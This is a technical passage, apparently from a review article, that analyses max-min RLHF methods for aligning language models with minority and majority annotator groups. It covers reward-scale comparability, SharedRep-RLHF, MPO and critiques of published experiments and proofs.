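Here C is a constant, b is an upper bound on the length of the parameter vector, and λ is a small number that one can set to 1/N_u. The factor γ is smaller when rewards can be large, because the exact size of a reward gap is hard to estimate from choices that are almost certain.

The bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons from the group, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons. If a dataset has 10,000 comparisons and 1% come from the minority, the minority's bound is about ten times the majority's. Apart from a small contribution from λ, the formula's distance measure gives weight to a feature only if the responses that the group compared differed on it. For example, if a group never compared a polite response with a rude one, the developer can learn almost nothing from its comparisons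 about how much it values politeness.

Max-min training makes these errors more harmful because, when the minority has the lowest score, the policy trains on the minority's reward model, which is the least accurate one.

Mukherjee and colleagues demonstrated the effect by repeating the film-review experiment of Chakraborty and colleagues with minority shares from 1% to 20%. As the minority shrank, the policy served the minority worse and scored well below a policy trained on the true rewards. Under MaxMin-RLHF, the two groups came close to parity only when the minority share reached about 20%. The original experiment used a 20% share, so it could not have revealed the problem.

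The 20% figure is not a general threshold, because the bound depends on the number of comparisons a group supplies rather than its share of the total. A group that makes up 2% of a dataset ten times as large would supply just as many. A developer who can recruit annotators could therefore oversample the minority, and the max-min objective would need no correction because it does not depend on group size.

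### Learning features from everyone's data

SharedRep-RLHF, the method that Mukherjee and colleagues propose, tries to get more out of a small group's comparisons by combining them with everyone else's. It assumes that each group's parameter vector has the form

φ_u = B w_u

where B is a matrix with d rows and K columns, and w_u is a list of K non-negative weights that sum to one. Each column of B defines a common scoring rule, perhaps one for brevity and another for correctness. A group's reward is then a weighted average of these rules. The method learns B from all the comparisons and fits the weights at the same time, with each group's comparisons counting towards its own weights. In the neural network, B is a linear layer placed after the language model's final features, and each group has a single output unit that reads from it.

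GPT-2's final layer has 768 features, so fitting a separate reward model for a group means estimating 768 parameters from that group's data alone. If B were already known and had two columns, we would only need to estimate one parameter for the group, because its two weights sum to one.

Mukherjee and colleagues give an error bound for the shared model that has the same form as the bound above, but with N, the total number of comparisons from all groups, in place of N_u. This can't be right in general, because it would imply the same accuracy for a group with five comparisons as for a group with five thousand, although only a group's own comparisons carry information about how it weighs the common rules. The mistake is in the proof, in the extended version of the paper, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025). One step adds up the estimation errors of all the groups and then treats them as if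 they were the same vector. A sound bound would need a separate term for the group's weights that shrinks only with the group's own data.

Having only two groups creates a further difficulty. If K is 1, both groups must have the same reward. If K is 2 or more, B can hold each group's parameter vector as a column, so the model allows any two reward functions. With fixed features, the best joint fit is then the same as two separate fits, so sharing B doesn't improve the fit. The matrix restricts the rewards usefully only when there are more groups than columns.

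Every experiment in the paper has two groups and at least two columns, so any advantage of SharedRep-RLHF must come from how the network trains and not from the estimator that the theory describes. The advantage may arise because both groups' comparisons update the shared layer. If training stops before the network has fitted the minority's few comparisons exactly, the majority's data will still influence the minority's reward.

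The paper also includes a theorem that SharedRep-RLHF keeps a fixed advantage over separate reward models no matter how much data there is, but the theorem's assumptions contradict each other. They require that, under every permitted reward function, the scores of responses to at least one prompt differ by some minimum amount, yet the permitted functions include one that gives every response a score of zero.

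### How much data it takes to find the worst-off group

A max-min method also has to work out which group is worst off, and Mukherjee and colleagues estimate how many comparisons are enough for this. Their answer depends on entropy, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over responses. Let Δ be the smallest difference in entropy between the policy that the worst-off group would choose for itself and the policy that any other group would choose. Leaving out factors that depend on the features and the required confidence, the number of comparisons is of order

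(1/β²) · ((log M + 2) / Δ)⁴

where M is the number of possible responses. This is in addition to the usual requirement for RLHF, which grows as 1/ε² if the policy has to come within ε of the best achievable value. The fourth power makes small gaps expensive, since halving Δ multiplies the number by 16. For most gaps the full formula is slightly worse, by a logarithmic factor.

This number of comparisons is an upper bound, so max-min training may need far fewer. In the example with three responses and two groups, the groups' own policies have equal entropy, so Δ is zero and the bound is infinite, even though the max-min policy leaves the groups equally well off and there is no single worst-off group to find. The proof also relies on the faulty error bound and on a claim that the worst-off group is always the one whose own policy has the highest entropy. If each group had a separate reward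 model, the same argument would require each group, including the smallest, to supply about the full number of comparisons.

### Results on simulated minorities

Mukherjee and colleagues compared SharedRep-RLHF with MaxMin-RLHF on film reviews from IMDb and school mathematics problems from GSM8K. They used formulas to score each response for each group, then generated preference labels from the scores. For the film reviews, the majority preferred short responses, while the minority gave 70% of the weight to positive sentiment and 30% to brevity. For the mathematics problems, both groups gave correctness 20% of the weight. The majority gave the other 80% to brevity, and the minority gave it to Socratic explanation, which leads the reader through guiding questions.

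The table shows the minority's average score under each method. The win rate is the percentage of prompts on which the method's response scored higher for the minority than that of a max-min policy trained on the true scores. That policy's average minority score was 0.81 on IMDb and 0.41 on GSM8K.

| Task and minority share | Score, MaxMin-RLHF | Score, SharedRep-RLHF | Win rate, MaxMin-RLHF | Win rate, SharedRep-RLHF |
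|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 21.4 | 25.3 |
| IMDb, 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 25.2 | 26.0 |
| IMDb, 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 28.3 | 31.8 |
| IMDb, 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 24.0 | 31.5 |
| GSM8K, 1% | 0.24 | 0.31 | 19.9 | 29.7 |
| GSM8K, 5% | 0.14 | 0.29 | 4.9 | 25.3 |
| GSM8K, 10% | 0.19 | 0.29 | 11.4 | 28.9 |
| GSM8K, 15% | 0.32 | 0.28 | 30.5 | 24.9 |
| GSM8K, 20% | 0.30 | 0.27 | 31.7 | 22.8 |

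On IMDb, SharedRep-RLHF was better for the minority than MaxMin-RLHF at every minority share. At 1%, it closed just under half the gap between MaxMin-RLHF and the reference policy. The majority's average score rose even more, from 0.45 to 0.69, as Mukherjee and colleagues report in the extended version. The majority had supplied 99% of the comparisons, so a shortage of its own data is unlikely to explain its low score under MaxMin-RLHF. More likely, much of the policy's training optimized an inaccurate estimate of the minority's reward, which helped neither group.

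On GSM8K, SharedRep-RLHF doubled the minority's score when the minority supplied 5% of the data, but MaxMin-RLHF did better at 15% and 20%. This fits the idea that sharing helps most when a group has little data. But some of the pattern must be noise. Under MaxMin-RLHF, the minority did better with 1% of the data than with 5% or 10%, and under SharedRep-RLHF its score drifted down as its share grew. The scores' margins of error, at most 0.004, are much too small to explain these changes and probably don't include the variation from retraining the models.

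A smaller experiment used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The minority cared only about helpfulness, while the majority gave 30% of the weight to helpfulness and 70% to harmlessness. The majority was worse off than the minority under both methods. At a 1% minority share, SharedRep-RLHF raised the minority's score from −0.04 to 0.02 but lowered the majority's from −0.12 to −0.33. Mukherjee and colleagues cite win rates, which barely changed, and present the result as a gain for the minority that did not compromise the majority. But SharedRep-RLHF did worse on the max-min objective, because the lowest score fell.

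The researchers gave every pair of groups a shared preference: brevity in the film reviews, correctness in mathematics and helpfulness in dialogue. They acknowledge that SharedRep-RLHF is designed to exploit this. They did not report how it performs with the groups from their replication, where the majority wanted only positive reviews and the minority only short ones. The results support sharing a representation when a small group agrees with the majority about something relevant, but they don't show what happens when it doesn't.

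### Reward models for individuals

*LoRe* (2025) applies the same idea to individuals and has the strongest tests of the recent alternatives considered here. It learns a set of common reward functions and gives each person their own weights on them, so it doesn't need to sort people into groups. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes the common functions as K output heads on one shared network. The shared structure restricts the rewards when there are more people than common functions, but it could not do so in the two-group experiments.

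One test of LoRe used comparisons of Reddit summaries from 20 people in the training data and 20 new people. For each new person, LoRe kept the common functions unchanged and learned the weights from 50 comparisons. Another test used PRISM, which contains feedback from 8,011 live conversations with 21 language models. LoRe predicted preferences better than two earlier methods, VPL and PAL, which represent each user by a learned code. Giving VPL and PAL more comparisons from a new user barely improved their predictions, because the codes hardly changed. The researchers repeated each of these few-comparison experiments 20 times with different samples, a check that the SharedRep-RLHF results lack.

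These tests measured how well the reward models predicted people's choices and did not involve training a max-min policy on those models. A developer could take the minimum over individuals instead of groups, but each person's weights would then be estimated from a few dozen comparisons, and the lowest score might come from the least accurate estimate. Grouping people with similar weights would reduce that risk, but the developer would again have to choose the number of groups.

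## Deciding which group is worst off

A max-min objective compares expected rewards across groups, so the rewards must be on a common scale. Preference comparisons don't establish that scale, however many each group provides. The zero point and unit of a group's reward depend partly on arbitrary details of training and on how noisy the group's choices are, and changing the zero point or the unit can change which group looks worst off.

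### Why separate reward models have separate scales

Comparisons determine only the differences between rewards, so each group's reward model can be off by its own constant. Because annotators compare responses to the same prompt, this constant can also differ from prompt to prompt. The training loss doesn't favor any value for it, so it depends on the model's initial weights and on side effects of later updates.

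With a single reward model, being off by a constant is harmless. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes the learned reward as a surrogate that developers tacitly assume leads to the same best policy as the true reward, and a reward that is off by a constant still does. But two rewards can each lead to the right policy for their own group without showing which group is better off.

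*Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares fitting one Bradley–Terry model on prompts from many domains to using a single rating system for chess, Go and poker. Separate reward models are like separate rating lists. A chess player's rating of 2000 can't be compared with a Go player's rating of 1900, because no game connects the two lists.

The unit is just as hard to compare. As Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain, the function that turns reward differences into choice probabilities also encodes how noisy the choices are. The Bradley–Terry model uses the same logistic function for everyone, so differences in noise have to show up in the rewards. Suppose two groups value responses equally, with values v, but group u chooses with noise level s_u:

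P_u(y preferred to y′) = σ((v(y) − v(y′)) / s_u)

The fitted reward is then v / s_u plus a constant, so doubling the noise halves every reward gap. A gap of 1, which predicts a 73% preference, becomes 0.5, which predicts 62%.

Other kinds of noise distort the scale unevenly. If half of a group's labels are random, a reward gap of 1 shrinks to 0.47 and a gap of 3 to 0.98. Disagreement within a group also tends to shrink the gaps, so a badly drawn group can end up with smaller gaps than a group whose members agree.

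Noiseless labels cause a different problem. In the film-review and mathematics experiments of Mukherjee and colleagues, the response with the higher true score always won the comparison. Once a reward model ranks every training pair correctly, doubling all its rewards lowers the loss, so there is no best finite scale. The scale then depends on regularization and on when training stops. The researchers had normalized the components of the true scores, but this normalization did not carry over to the learned rewards because the labels recorded only which response scored higher.

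### What a change of scale does to the policy

In the three-response example, A is worth 1 to group 1 and 0 to group 2, B is worth 0 to group 1 and 1 to group 2, and C is worth 0.6 to both. Without the KL penalty, the max-min policy always gives response C.

Adding 1 to all of group 2's rewards doesn't change the choices group 2 would make in the comparisons. But its expected reward is then at least 1 under every policy, and group 1's is at most 1, so group 1 determines the objective. The policy then always answers A, which is group 2's least preferred response.

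The opposite happens if group 2's annotators are less consistent and their noisier labels halve its rewards. B is then worth 0.5 to group 2 and C is worth 0.3. The max-min policy answers B with probability 0.375 and C with probability 0.625, which gives both groups an expected reward of 0.375. On the original scale, this raises group 2's reward from 0.6 to 0.75 and lowers group 1's from 0.6 to 0.375.

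An indifferent group can cause an even bigger problem. Suppose a third group has no preference between A, B and C and chooses among them at random. A constant reward of either 0 or 1 fits those choices perfectly. If the reward model assigns 1 to everything, the group never affects the policy. If it assigns 0, no group ever scores lower, and no policy can raise the group's reward. With any KL penalty, the max-min policy is then the reference model, so the other two groups gain nothing from training.

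### Whether linear rewards fix the zero point

Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge that preference comparisons determine each group's reward only up to an additive constant, which can differ between groups. They argue that assuming linear rewards restricts the possible rewards enough to make comparisons across groups well defined. The assumption can do this, but only by making the zero point depend on an arbitrary choice of features.

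Suppose one feature measures brevity as minus the number of words, and a group values each word saved at 0.01. A 200-word response then contributes −2 to the group's reward. If the developer instead measures brevity as 500 minus the number of words, the same response contributes 3. The group's reward differences between responses stay the same, but its average reward rises by 5, while a group that doesn't care about length sees no change. Both versions of the feature satisfy the linearity assumption.

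Some features, such as the prompt's topic, depend only on the prompt. They cancel out when two responses to the same prompt are compared, so the comparison data can't determine their weights, but those weights still affect a group's average reward.

Mukherjee and colleagues mention an earlier method that subtracts a fixed vector from the features before calculating expected rewards. They omit this subtraction for clarity and say their results still hold with it. The subtraction makes no substantive difference for a single group, but with several groups it lowers each group's score by a different amount and can therefore change which group scores lowest.

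### The claim that the worst-off group has the highest entropy

The same problem undermines a lemma that Mukherjee and colleagues use to estimate how much data max-min training needs. According to the lemma, the worst-off group under the max-min policy is the one whose own best policy, π_u, has the highest entropy.

Adding any constant to r_u shifts the group's expected reward by that constant but leaves π_u and its entropy unchanged. The lemma can therefore hold only with a condition that fixes each group's constant, and the extended version of the paper doesn't state one.

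The proof shows where the condition should enter. The first section's identity for a group's loss can be rearranged as

R_u(π) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β E[log Z_u(x)] − β KL(π ‖ π_u)

where Z_u(x) is the sum that normalizes π_u. The first term on the right is the best penalized reward that the group could get from any policy. Mukherjee and colleagues drop this term, although it differs between groups. What remains is the group's shortfall from its own best policy, so from that line on the proof concerns the group with the largest shortfall instead of the group with the lowest reward.

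A later step in the proof fails even if the dropped terms are equal. It replaces the average of −log π_u over responses drawn from the max-min policy with the average over responses drawn from π_u, which is the entropy of π_u. These two averages can rank the groups differently.

The group with the highest entropy can be the best off, as the indifferent group shows. With β = 0.1 and a uniform reference model, the dropped term is 0.89 for groups 1 and 2, and giving the third group a reward of 0.89 for every response makes all three terms equal. The max-min policy from the second section answers C 58% of the time and gives groups 1 and 2 an expected reward of 0.56 each. The third group's expected reward is 0.89, although its entropy is 1.10 against 0.09 for the other two.

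The lemma holds in some cases, such as when the reference model is uniform, all rewards are positive, and one group's rewards are half of another's. The group with the smaller rewards then has both the lower expected reward and the higher entropy. But if all the rewards are negative, halving a group's rewards makes it better off, and its entropy is still higher. High entropy indicates weak or noisy preferences, which doesn't mean the group is badly served.

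The training algorithm selects the group with the lowest estimated reward and doesn't calculate entropies, so the error affects the estimate of how much data is enough but not the experiments.

### Comparing people's levels and gains

Economists and philosophers call the underlying difficulty the problem of interpersonal comparison. Lionel Robbins argued in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932) that no observation can test whether one person's satisfaction is greater than another's. John Harsanyi was more permissive. In the 1955 paper that contains his theorem on adding up utilities, he argued that if two people are alike in every relevant way we can observe, we have no good reason to assume a hidden difference in their satisfaction.

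As in Sen's cake-dividing problem, max-min requires comparing how well off people are, whereas a weighted sum requires comparing only their gains and losses. In training, adding 1 to all of group 2's rewards raises the weighted sum equally under every policy, so the best policy for that sum stays the same, but the max-min choice can change. Changing the unit of group 2's rewards can alter the choice under both rules.

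### Five ways to measure how well a group is doing

A developer can compare the groups' raw expected rewards or use a measure that removes the arbitrary zero point, the arbitrary unit, or both. The table shows which policy each measure selects in the three-response example, with no KL penalty and a uniform reference model. Shortfall is the only measure where lower is better, so for shortfall the rule minimizes the largest value.

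| Yardstick | Original rewards | 1 added to group 2's rewards | Group 2's rewards halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw reward | C | A | B 37.5%, C 62.5% |
| Gain over the reference model | C | C | B 4%, C 96% |
| Shortfall from the group's own best policy | C | C | A 29%, C 71% |
| Standardized reward | C | C | C |
| Win rate against the reference model | Any policy with equal chances of A and B | The same | The same |

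Comparing **raw rewards** assumes that zero points and units are comparable across groups. Chakraborty and colleagues use raw rewards to select the group for each training step, and their algorithm as printed doesn't rescale them. Mukherjee and colleagues also compare raw rewards, after subtracting the same allowance for estimation error from every group. Even if all groups had the same noise level, the unit wouldn't measure importance, because people can be very consistent about things that matter little to them.

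**Gain over the reference model** is R_u(π) − R_u(π_ref), which cancels the constant. It treats the reference model as a fair starting point, which is hard to defend if that model already favours one group. Suppose the reference model answers A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each, so that group 1 starts at 0.86 and group 2 at 0.16. Maximizing the smaller gain gives a policy that answers A 70% of the time and C 30%. Both groups gain 0.02, which leaves group 2 at 0.18, although always answering C would give it 0.6. The fixed vector that Mukherjee and colleagues leave out would produce this measure if it were the reference model's average features.

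**Shortfall**, often called regret, is how far a group is below the best it could get. It also cancels the constant. Chakraborty and colleagues use it in their impossibility theorem, and Mukherjee and colleagues use a version without the KL penalty to compare reward-learning methods, but neither trains a policy on it. It assumes that groups with equal shortfalls have equal claims. That would give low priority to speakers of a language the model handles badly, since even their best policy may be poor.

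In the example, noise affects shortfall and raw reward in opposite ways. Halving group 2's rewards makes its losses look smaller, so the policy moves towards A and group 2's reward on the original scale falls from 0.6 to 0.43. But shortfall is the only one of the five measures that reliably ignores an indifferent group, because such a group loses nothing under any policy. Under gain, standardized reward and win rate, that group's score stays at the reference model's level whatever the policy. No policy can then have a higher minimum than the reference model, so with any KL penalty the objective selects the reference model.

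A **standardized reward** is the reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. This removes both the additive constant and the unit, but it assumes that a change of one standard deviation matters equally to every group. If well-off customers mildly dislike reading about the Pell Grant and poorer students badly need to know about it, standardizing could give the two preferences similar weight.

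In *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026) standardize rewards in this way, using a running record of each group's past rewards. Their method, P-GRPO, trains a model that receives information about the user's preferences, and it does not use a max-min objective. They assume that some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, and give the example of a majority whose rewards average 0.8 and a minority whose rewards average 0.3. Max-min on raw rewards would treat the minority as worse off, whereas P-GRPO treats a reward of 0.3 as average for that group.

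On a film-recommendation task with four options, a model trained with P-GRPO chose the right film 65.8% of the time, against 63.8% for one trained with the standard algorithm. The reward was mainly for picking the right film, so its scale was already the same for everyone. The result suggests that standardizing rewards helps a model learn from mixed groups, but it doesn't show which group is worse off. Standardizing against a running record of each group's rewards would also work poorly for max-min training, because each group's average would stay near zero as its record caught up with the policy. A developer would need a fixed baseline, such as the mean and spread of each group's rewards under the reference model.

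**Win rate** is the share of prompts on which a group prefers the policy's response to a competitor's. It doesn't depend on the constant or the unit, but it doesn't measure how much better or worse a response is. In the example, always answering C ties with a coin flip between A and B, and it would still tie if C were worth 0.9 to both groups. Win rates also depend on the competitor. Chakraborty and colleagues had GPT-4 compare their policy with the base model, while Mukherjee and colleagues compared theirs with a max-min policy trained on the true scores.

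Both papers therefore use raw reward to choose the worst-off group, but they prove theorems about shortfall and report win rates. A policy that raises the lowest raw reward may leave the lowest win rate unchanged or reduce it. Group-robust preference optimization, which has no separate reward model, compares groups by training loss.

Other kinds of feedback could supply some of the missing information. Halpern and colleagues list numerical ratings as one alternative to comparisons. Ratings on a scale from "useless" to "fully answers my question" provide a zero point and a unit if different groups use the words in the same way. A developer could partly check this by asking every group to rate a few responses whose usefulness is not in dispute, such as an answer to the wrong question.

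## Training one policy for the lowest-scoring group

A developer who has a reward model for each group and a way to compare their scores can train the policy. MaxMin-RLHF does this with ordinary reinforcement learning, except that the group supplying the reward can change from one step to the next. Chakraborty and colleagues reported in 2024 that the method served both groups well, but their main test was too small to establish this and provides little evidence about groups that want opposite things.

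### The training loop

Training starts from the reference model and repeats four steps:

1. Draw a batch of prompts and sample the current policy's responses to them.
2. Score every response with every group's reward model, and average each group's scores over the batch.
3. Pick the group with the lowest average.
4. Update the policy to raise that group's reward minus the KL penalty, ignoring the other groups' scores.

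The update uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO makes a response more likely if it scored better than expected and less likely if it scored worse. It also removes the incentive to change the probability of any token (a word or part of a word) by more than a set fraction in each update. Wang and colleagues set this fraction to 20% when they ran MaxMin-RLHF.

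The printed algorithm doesn't specify how many responses to sample or how many PPO updates to make before choosing a group again. Batch size affects which objective the loop optimizes. If each batch held a single prompt, the loop would find the lowest group separately for each prompt, which is the stricter rule from the second section. Larger batches bring it closer to the intended rule, which averages over all prompts before taking the minimum.

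Larger batches also make the choice of group more reliable. If a group's rewards have a standard deviation of 1, its average over 100 responses is typically off by about 0.1. The loop can then pick the wrong group when two groups have similar averages, but this does little harm because both score almost equally low.

Switching groups also makes PPO's updates less accurate at first. PPO trains a second network to predict rewards and uses its predictions to judge whether a response did better than expected. Just after a switch, that network still predicts the previous group's rewards. A developer could avoid this by training a separate predictor for each group.

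### Why the steps have to be small

When one group's reward is clearly the lowest, a small enough policy change that raises it also raises the minimum, since that group stays the lowest. Raising the minimum is harder when groups are nearly tied, because a step that helps one may push another below it.

The three-response example shows how small steps overcome this problem. Response A has a reward of 1 for group 1 and 0 for group 2, B has 0 for group 1 and 1 for group 2, and C has 0.6 for both. Apart from normalization and the KL penalty, a small step for a group raises each response's log-probability in proportion to that group's reward. One step for each group therefore adds 1 unit to A, 1 to B and 1.2 to C, so C becomes more likely relative to A and B even though it is neither group's favorite.

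Optimizing fully for one group at a time removes this effect. The best policy for a group depends only on the reference model and that group's rewards, not on earlier steps. With β = 0.1 and a uniform reference model, training fully for group 1 produces a policy that answers A 98% of the time and gives group 2 an expected reward of 0.01. The loop then picks group 2 and trains a policy that answers B 98% of the time. It alternates between these two policies forever, and the probability of C never exceeds 2%.

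A simplified update covers everything between these extremes. Suppose each step moves the policy a fraction α of the way towards the selected group's own best policy π_u, measured in log-probabilities:

log π_new = (1 − α) log π_old + α log π_u + constant

This is the exact solution if the developer adds a second KL penalty for moving away from the previous policy. PPO's limit on each update only approximates that penalty. In the example, the loop eventually alternates between two mirror-image policies. The table shows the one that follows a step for group 1.

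| Step size α | Probability of A, B, C | Expected reward, group 1 | Expected reward, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (full optimization) | 0.98, 0.00, 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.65, 0.02, 0.33 | 0.84 | 0.22 |
| 0.1 | 0.27, 0.16, 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.22, 0.21, 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.55 |

Steps of 0.01 come very close to the max-min policy, which gives both groups 0.56. Steps of 0.1 leave the lower group with 0.50, less than the 0.53 it gets from the untrained reference model.

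The usual remedy is to shrink the step size during training. For a concave objective, this brings the best policy found so far arbitrarily close to the optimum, but the objective is not concave in a neural network's parameters. The published algorithm also returns the last policy, whose final update may have favoured one group. A developer would do better to save several versions and keep the one whose lowest group score on held-out prompts is highest.

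### Hard switching and gradual weights

A developer can also give each group a weight, train on the weighted sum of rewards, and gradually move weight towards low-scoring groups, instead of switching between groups. The next section gives a rule for doing this. In the example, equal weights give C a weighted score of 0.6 and A and B 0.5 each, so even fully optimizing the weighted sum leads to the max-min policy.

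The weights now have to change slowly. Raising group 1's weight from 0.50 to 0.53 lowers group 2's expected reward from 0.56 to 0.49. Gradual weights average over many noisy batches, whereas hard switching relies on the latest one. But gradual weights also lag, so a group that has caught up keeps its extra weight for a while.

Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, compared the two approaches using Google's small Gemma 2B model. They took questions from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes Surveys and treated each country as a group. In one task, the model ranked four answers by how popular it expected them to be with "a typical group". For each country, a small predictor trained on that country's answers also ranked them, and the country's reward measured how well the model's ranking matched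 the predictor's.

The adaptive method gives more weight to countries with low past scores, but it uses the plain average when the countries' current rewards are nearly equal. The table shows results for a reward that gave credit for each answer in the right position, with more credit for higher positions.

| How training combined the countries' rewards | Average score | Lowest country's score |
|---|---|---|
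| Hard minimum | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Adaptive weights | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Plain average | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Maximum | 0.54 | 0.45 |

The hard minimum came last in both columns, and the plain average did best for the lowest country. Srewa and colleagues write that adaptive weights did best for the worst-served group, with a score of 0.61, but their table lists 0.61 as the average over countries. The lowest country's scores differ by at most 0.03 between methods and have no error bars, so they don't establish a ranking.

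The experiment also wasn't a direct test of MaxMin-RLHF, because it took the minimum separately for each question, so a different country could set the reward each time. In a second task, the model predicted what share of people would choose each answer. On one of the reward measures for that task, the countries' scores were already so similar before PPO that the adaptive rule would have defaulted to the plain average. As expected, the two methods produced identical rank correlations, 0.28 on average and 0.19 for the lowest country. Groups need to disagree more than this for the choice between hard switching and gradual weights to matter much.

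Two of the paper's reward formulas are distances, so lower values are better. Unless the code reverses their sign, taking the minimum selects the best-served country.

Both approaches take more compute and storage than training with a single reward model. With ten groups, the developer has to train and store ten reward models and score every sampled response ten times. The policy still generates each response once, so the extra time should be modest for two or three groups. If the reward models share one network with a separate output for each group, as in SharedRep-RLHF, scoring takes little more compute than with one group.

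### Tests on GPT-2 and Tulu2-7B

Chakraborty and colleagues first tried the loop on the GPT-2 film-review task from the first section, where 80% of the simulated annotators wanted positive reviews and 20% wanted short ones. The max-min policy generated reviews that were both positive and short, unlike the policy trained on a pooled reward.

A short, positive review suits both groups, so this result shows that max-min training can stop a developer from neglecting a preference that few annotators expressed, but not how the method handles a real trade-off. Chakraborty and colleagues also didn't compare max-min with a fixed, equally weighted sum of the two groups' rewards, so the improvement might come entirely from having separate reward models.

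The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and three pairs of groups simulated by GPT-4. Each pair had different instructions:

- **P1:** Group A was the elementary-school group from the first section, and group B was the PhD group.
- **P2:** Group A preferred concise responses, and group B preferred very informative ones that left out no background.
- **P3:** Group A preferred friendly, funny responses, and group B preferred unfriendly ones.

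The researchers used 10,000 instructions to generate responses, collect comparisons and run PPO. For the baselines, they trained policies on a single pooled reward model that mixed groups A and B in ratios from 1:1 to 10:1, with group A as the majority in the unequal mixtures. GPT-4 then compared each trained policy with the original Tulu2-7B on 50 prompts, judging once by each group's preferences. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the trained policy won.

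| Training | P1 A | P1 B | P2 A | P2 B | P3 A | P3 B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 57.50 | 60.00 | 54.50 | 56.00 | 57.78 | 55.56 |
| Pooled, 1:1 | 56.00 | 51.97 | 53.73 | 54.00 | 55.85 | 52.62 |
| Pooled, 2:1 | 57.78 | 44.00 | 55.55 | 51.72 | 55.56 | 48.89 |
| Pooled, 6:1 | 54.81 | 48.00 | 52.14 | 49.40 | 58.06 | 46.67 |
| Pooled, 10:1 | 55.11 | 45.08 | 53.96 | 45.98 | 56.00 | 45.00 |

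Max-min had the highest win rate for group B in all three sets. In P3, it won 55.56% of comparisons by the unfriendly group's standard, against 45.00% for the pooled model at 10:1. It also did slightly better by the friendly group's standard, at 57.78% against 56.00%. The best pooled model for group A beat max-min in every set, but by no more than about one point.

### How much the win rates show

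A win rate near 50% on 50 prompts has a standard error of about 7 points. The difference between two such win rates has a standard error of about 10 points, or somewhat less if the two policies tend to succeed on the same prompts. The 10.56-point gap for the unfriendly group is therefore about one standard error.

Combining the three sets gives somewhat stronger evidence. Group B's average win rate is 57.2% under max-min and 45.4% for the pooled models at 10:1. The sets share the same 50 prompts, so they aren't independent. If they were, the gap of about 12 points would be roughly two standard errors. Some comparisons also seem to be missing. A win rate of 57.78% isn't possible with 50 comparisons, even if ties count as half a win, but it matches 26 out of 45.

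The 10:1 baseline also makes max-min look better than a like-for-like comparison would. Chakraborty and colleagues say the users in the max-min data are split evenly between the two groups, so the fair baseline appears to be the pooled model trained at 1:1. Max-min beats that model by 8.0, 2.0 and 2.9 points for group B in the three sets, and by 1.5, 0.8 and 1.9 points for group A. The average lead across both groups is about 3 points, which could easily be chance. The experiment doesn't test max-min when one group supplies ten times as much data as the other, although the argument for the method depends on situations like that.

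The groups also did not clearly conflict. If two groups wanted exactly opposite things, every win by one group's standard would be a loss by the other's, and their win rates would add up to 100. The sums are 100.2, 99.9 and 101.0 for the pooled models at 10:1, and 117.5, 110.5 and 113.3 for max-min. Leaving noise aside, the max-min policy must have beaten the original model by both standards on some prompts, perhaps because PPO improved something that GPT-4 rewards regardless of its instructions. A convincing test of max-min under conflict would report how much one group lost for the other to gain.

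GPT-4 also supplied the training preferences and judged the results. This favours every method trained on those preferences, so it needn't bias the comparison between them, but the results don't show whether people would notice the improvement.

Errors in the reward models also limit what the loop can achieve. In tests by Mukherjee and colleagues, MaxMin-RLHF did clearly worse for a 20% minority than a max-min policy trained on the true scores. Since both policies had the same objective, most of the shortfall probably comes from the reward models.

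### Combining separately trained policies

Mixing Preference Optimization (MPO) (Wang et al., 2025) trains a separate policy for each group or quality, for example with DPO, and combines them afterwards instead of using the loop. The combined policy is the normalized product described in the second section, with each policy's probabilities raised to the power of its weight. Once the separate policies are trained, only the weights are left to learn.

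MPO starts with equal weights. At each step, it draws one prompt, samples 40 responses from the reference model, and calculates how likely each response is under each of the trained policies. It uses these probabilities to estimate the slope of the dual objective and moves some weight towards the groups that fare worst under the current mixture. The final weights are the average over all steps. Each step takes little compute because the policies never change.

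Wang and colleagues show that the error in the dual has two parts. One shrinks with the square root of the number of steps. The other comes from sampling a limited number of responses per prompt, and only increasing that number can reduce it.

The paper's printed algorithm leaves out a factor that the derivation requires. Since the responses come from the reference model, the calculation has to divide each policy's probability by the reference model's. Without this correction, responses with high probability under the reference model count too much. Short responses usually have higher probabilities than long ones, so the weights could mostly reflect short answers. The omission may be only a misprint, but a developer should implement the version in the derivation.

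MPO also answers a slightly different question from MaxMin-RLHF. Before taking the minimum, it subtracts from each group's reward the best penalized reward that the group could get on that prompt. By the identity from the first section, this turns the objective into

max over π of min over u of −β KL(π ‖ π_u)

MPO minimizes the largest shortfall from a group's own best policy, whereas MaxMin-RLHF raises the lowest raw reward. Using shortfalls suits MPO because it relies on DPO, and a DPO policy determines a group's reward only up to a constant for each prompt. The constant cancels out of the shortfall, so it can't affect which group counts as worst off. However, MPO has to assume that groups with equal shortfalls deserve equal priority. In the three-response example, both methods choose the same policy because the groups' rewards are symmetric.

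MaxMin-RLHF needs several reward models but trains only one policy, in one run, although Wang and colleagues say it needs several RLHF runs. They present MPO as needing much less computation. But MPO needs a training run for every group or quality, so it saves computation only if those runs together use less than training the reward models and running PPO once.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that MPO also has to keep all the policies in memory after training, while MaxMin-RLHF leaves the developer with a single model. Generating text exactly from MPO's mixture is also impractical, because the product applies to whole responses and there are too many possible responses to add up their probabilities. Multiplying the policies' probabilities one token at a time is practical, but it generally gives a different distribution.

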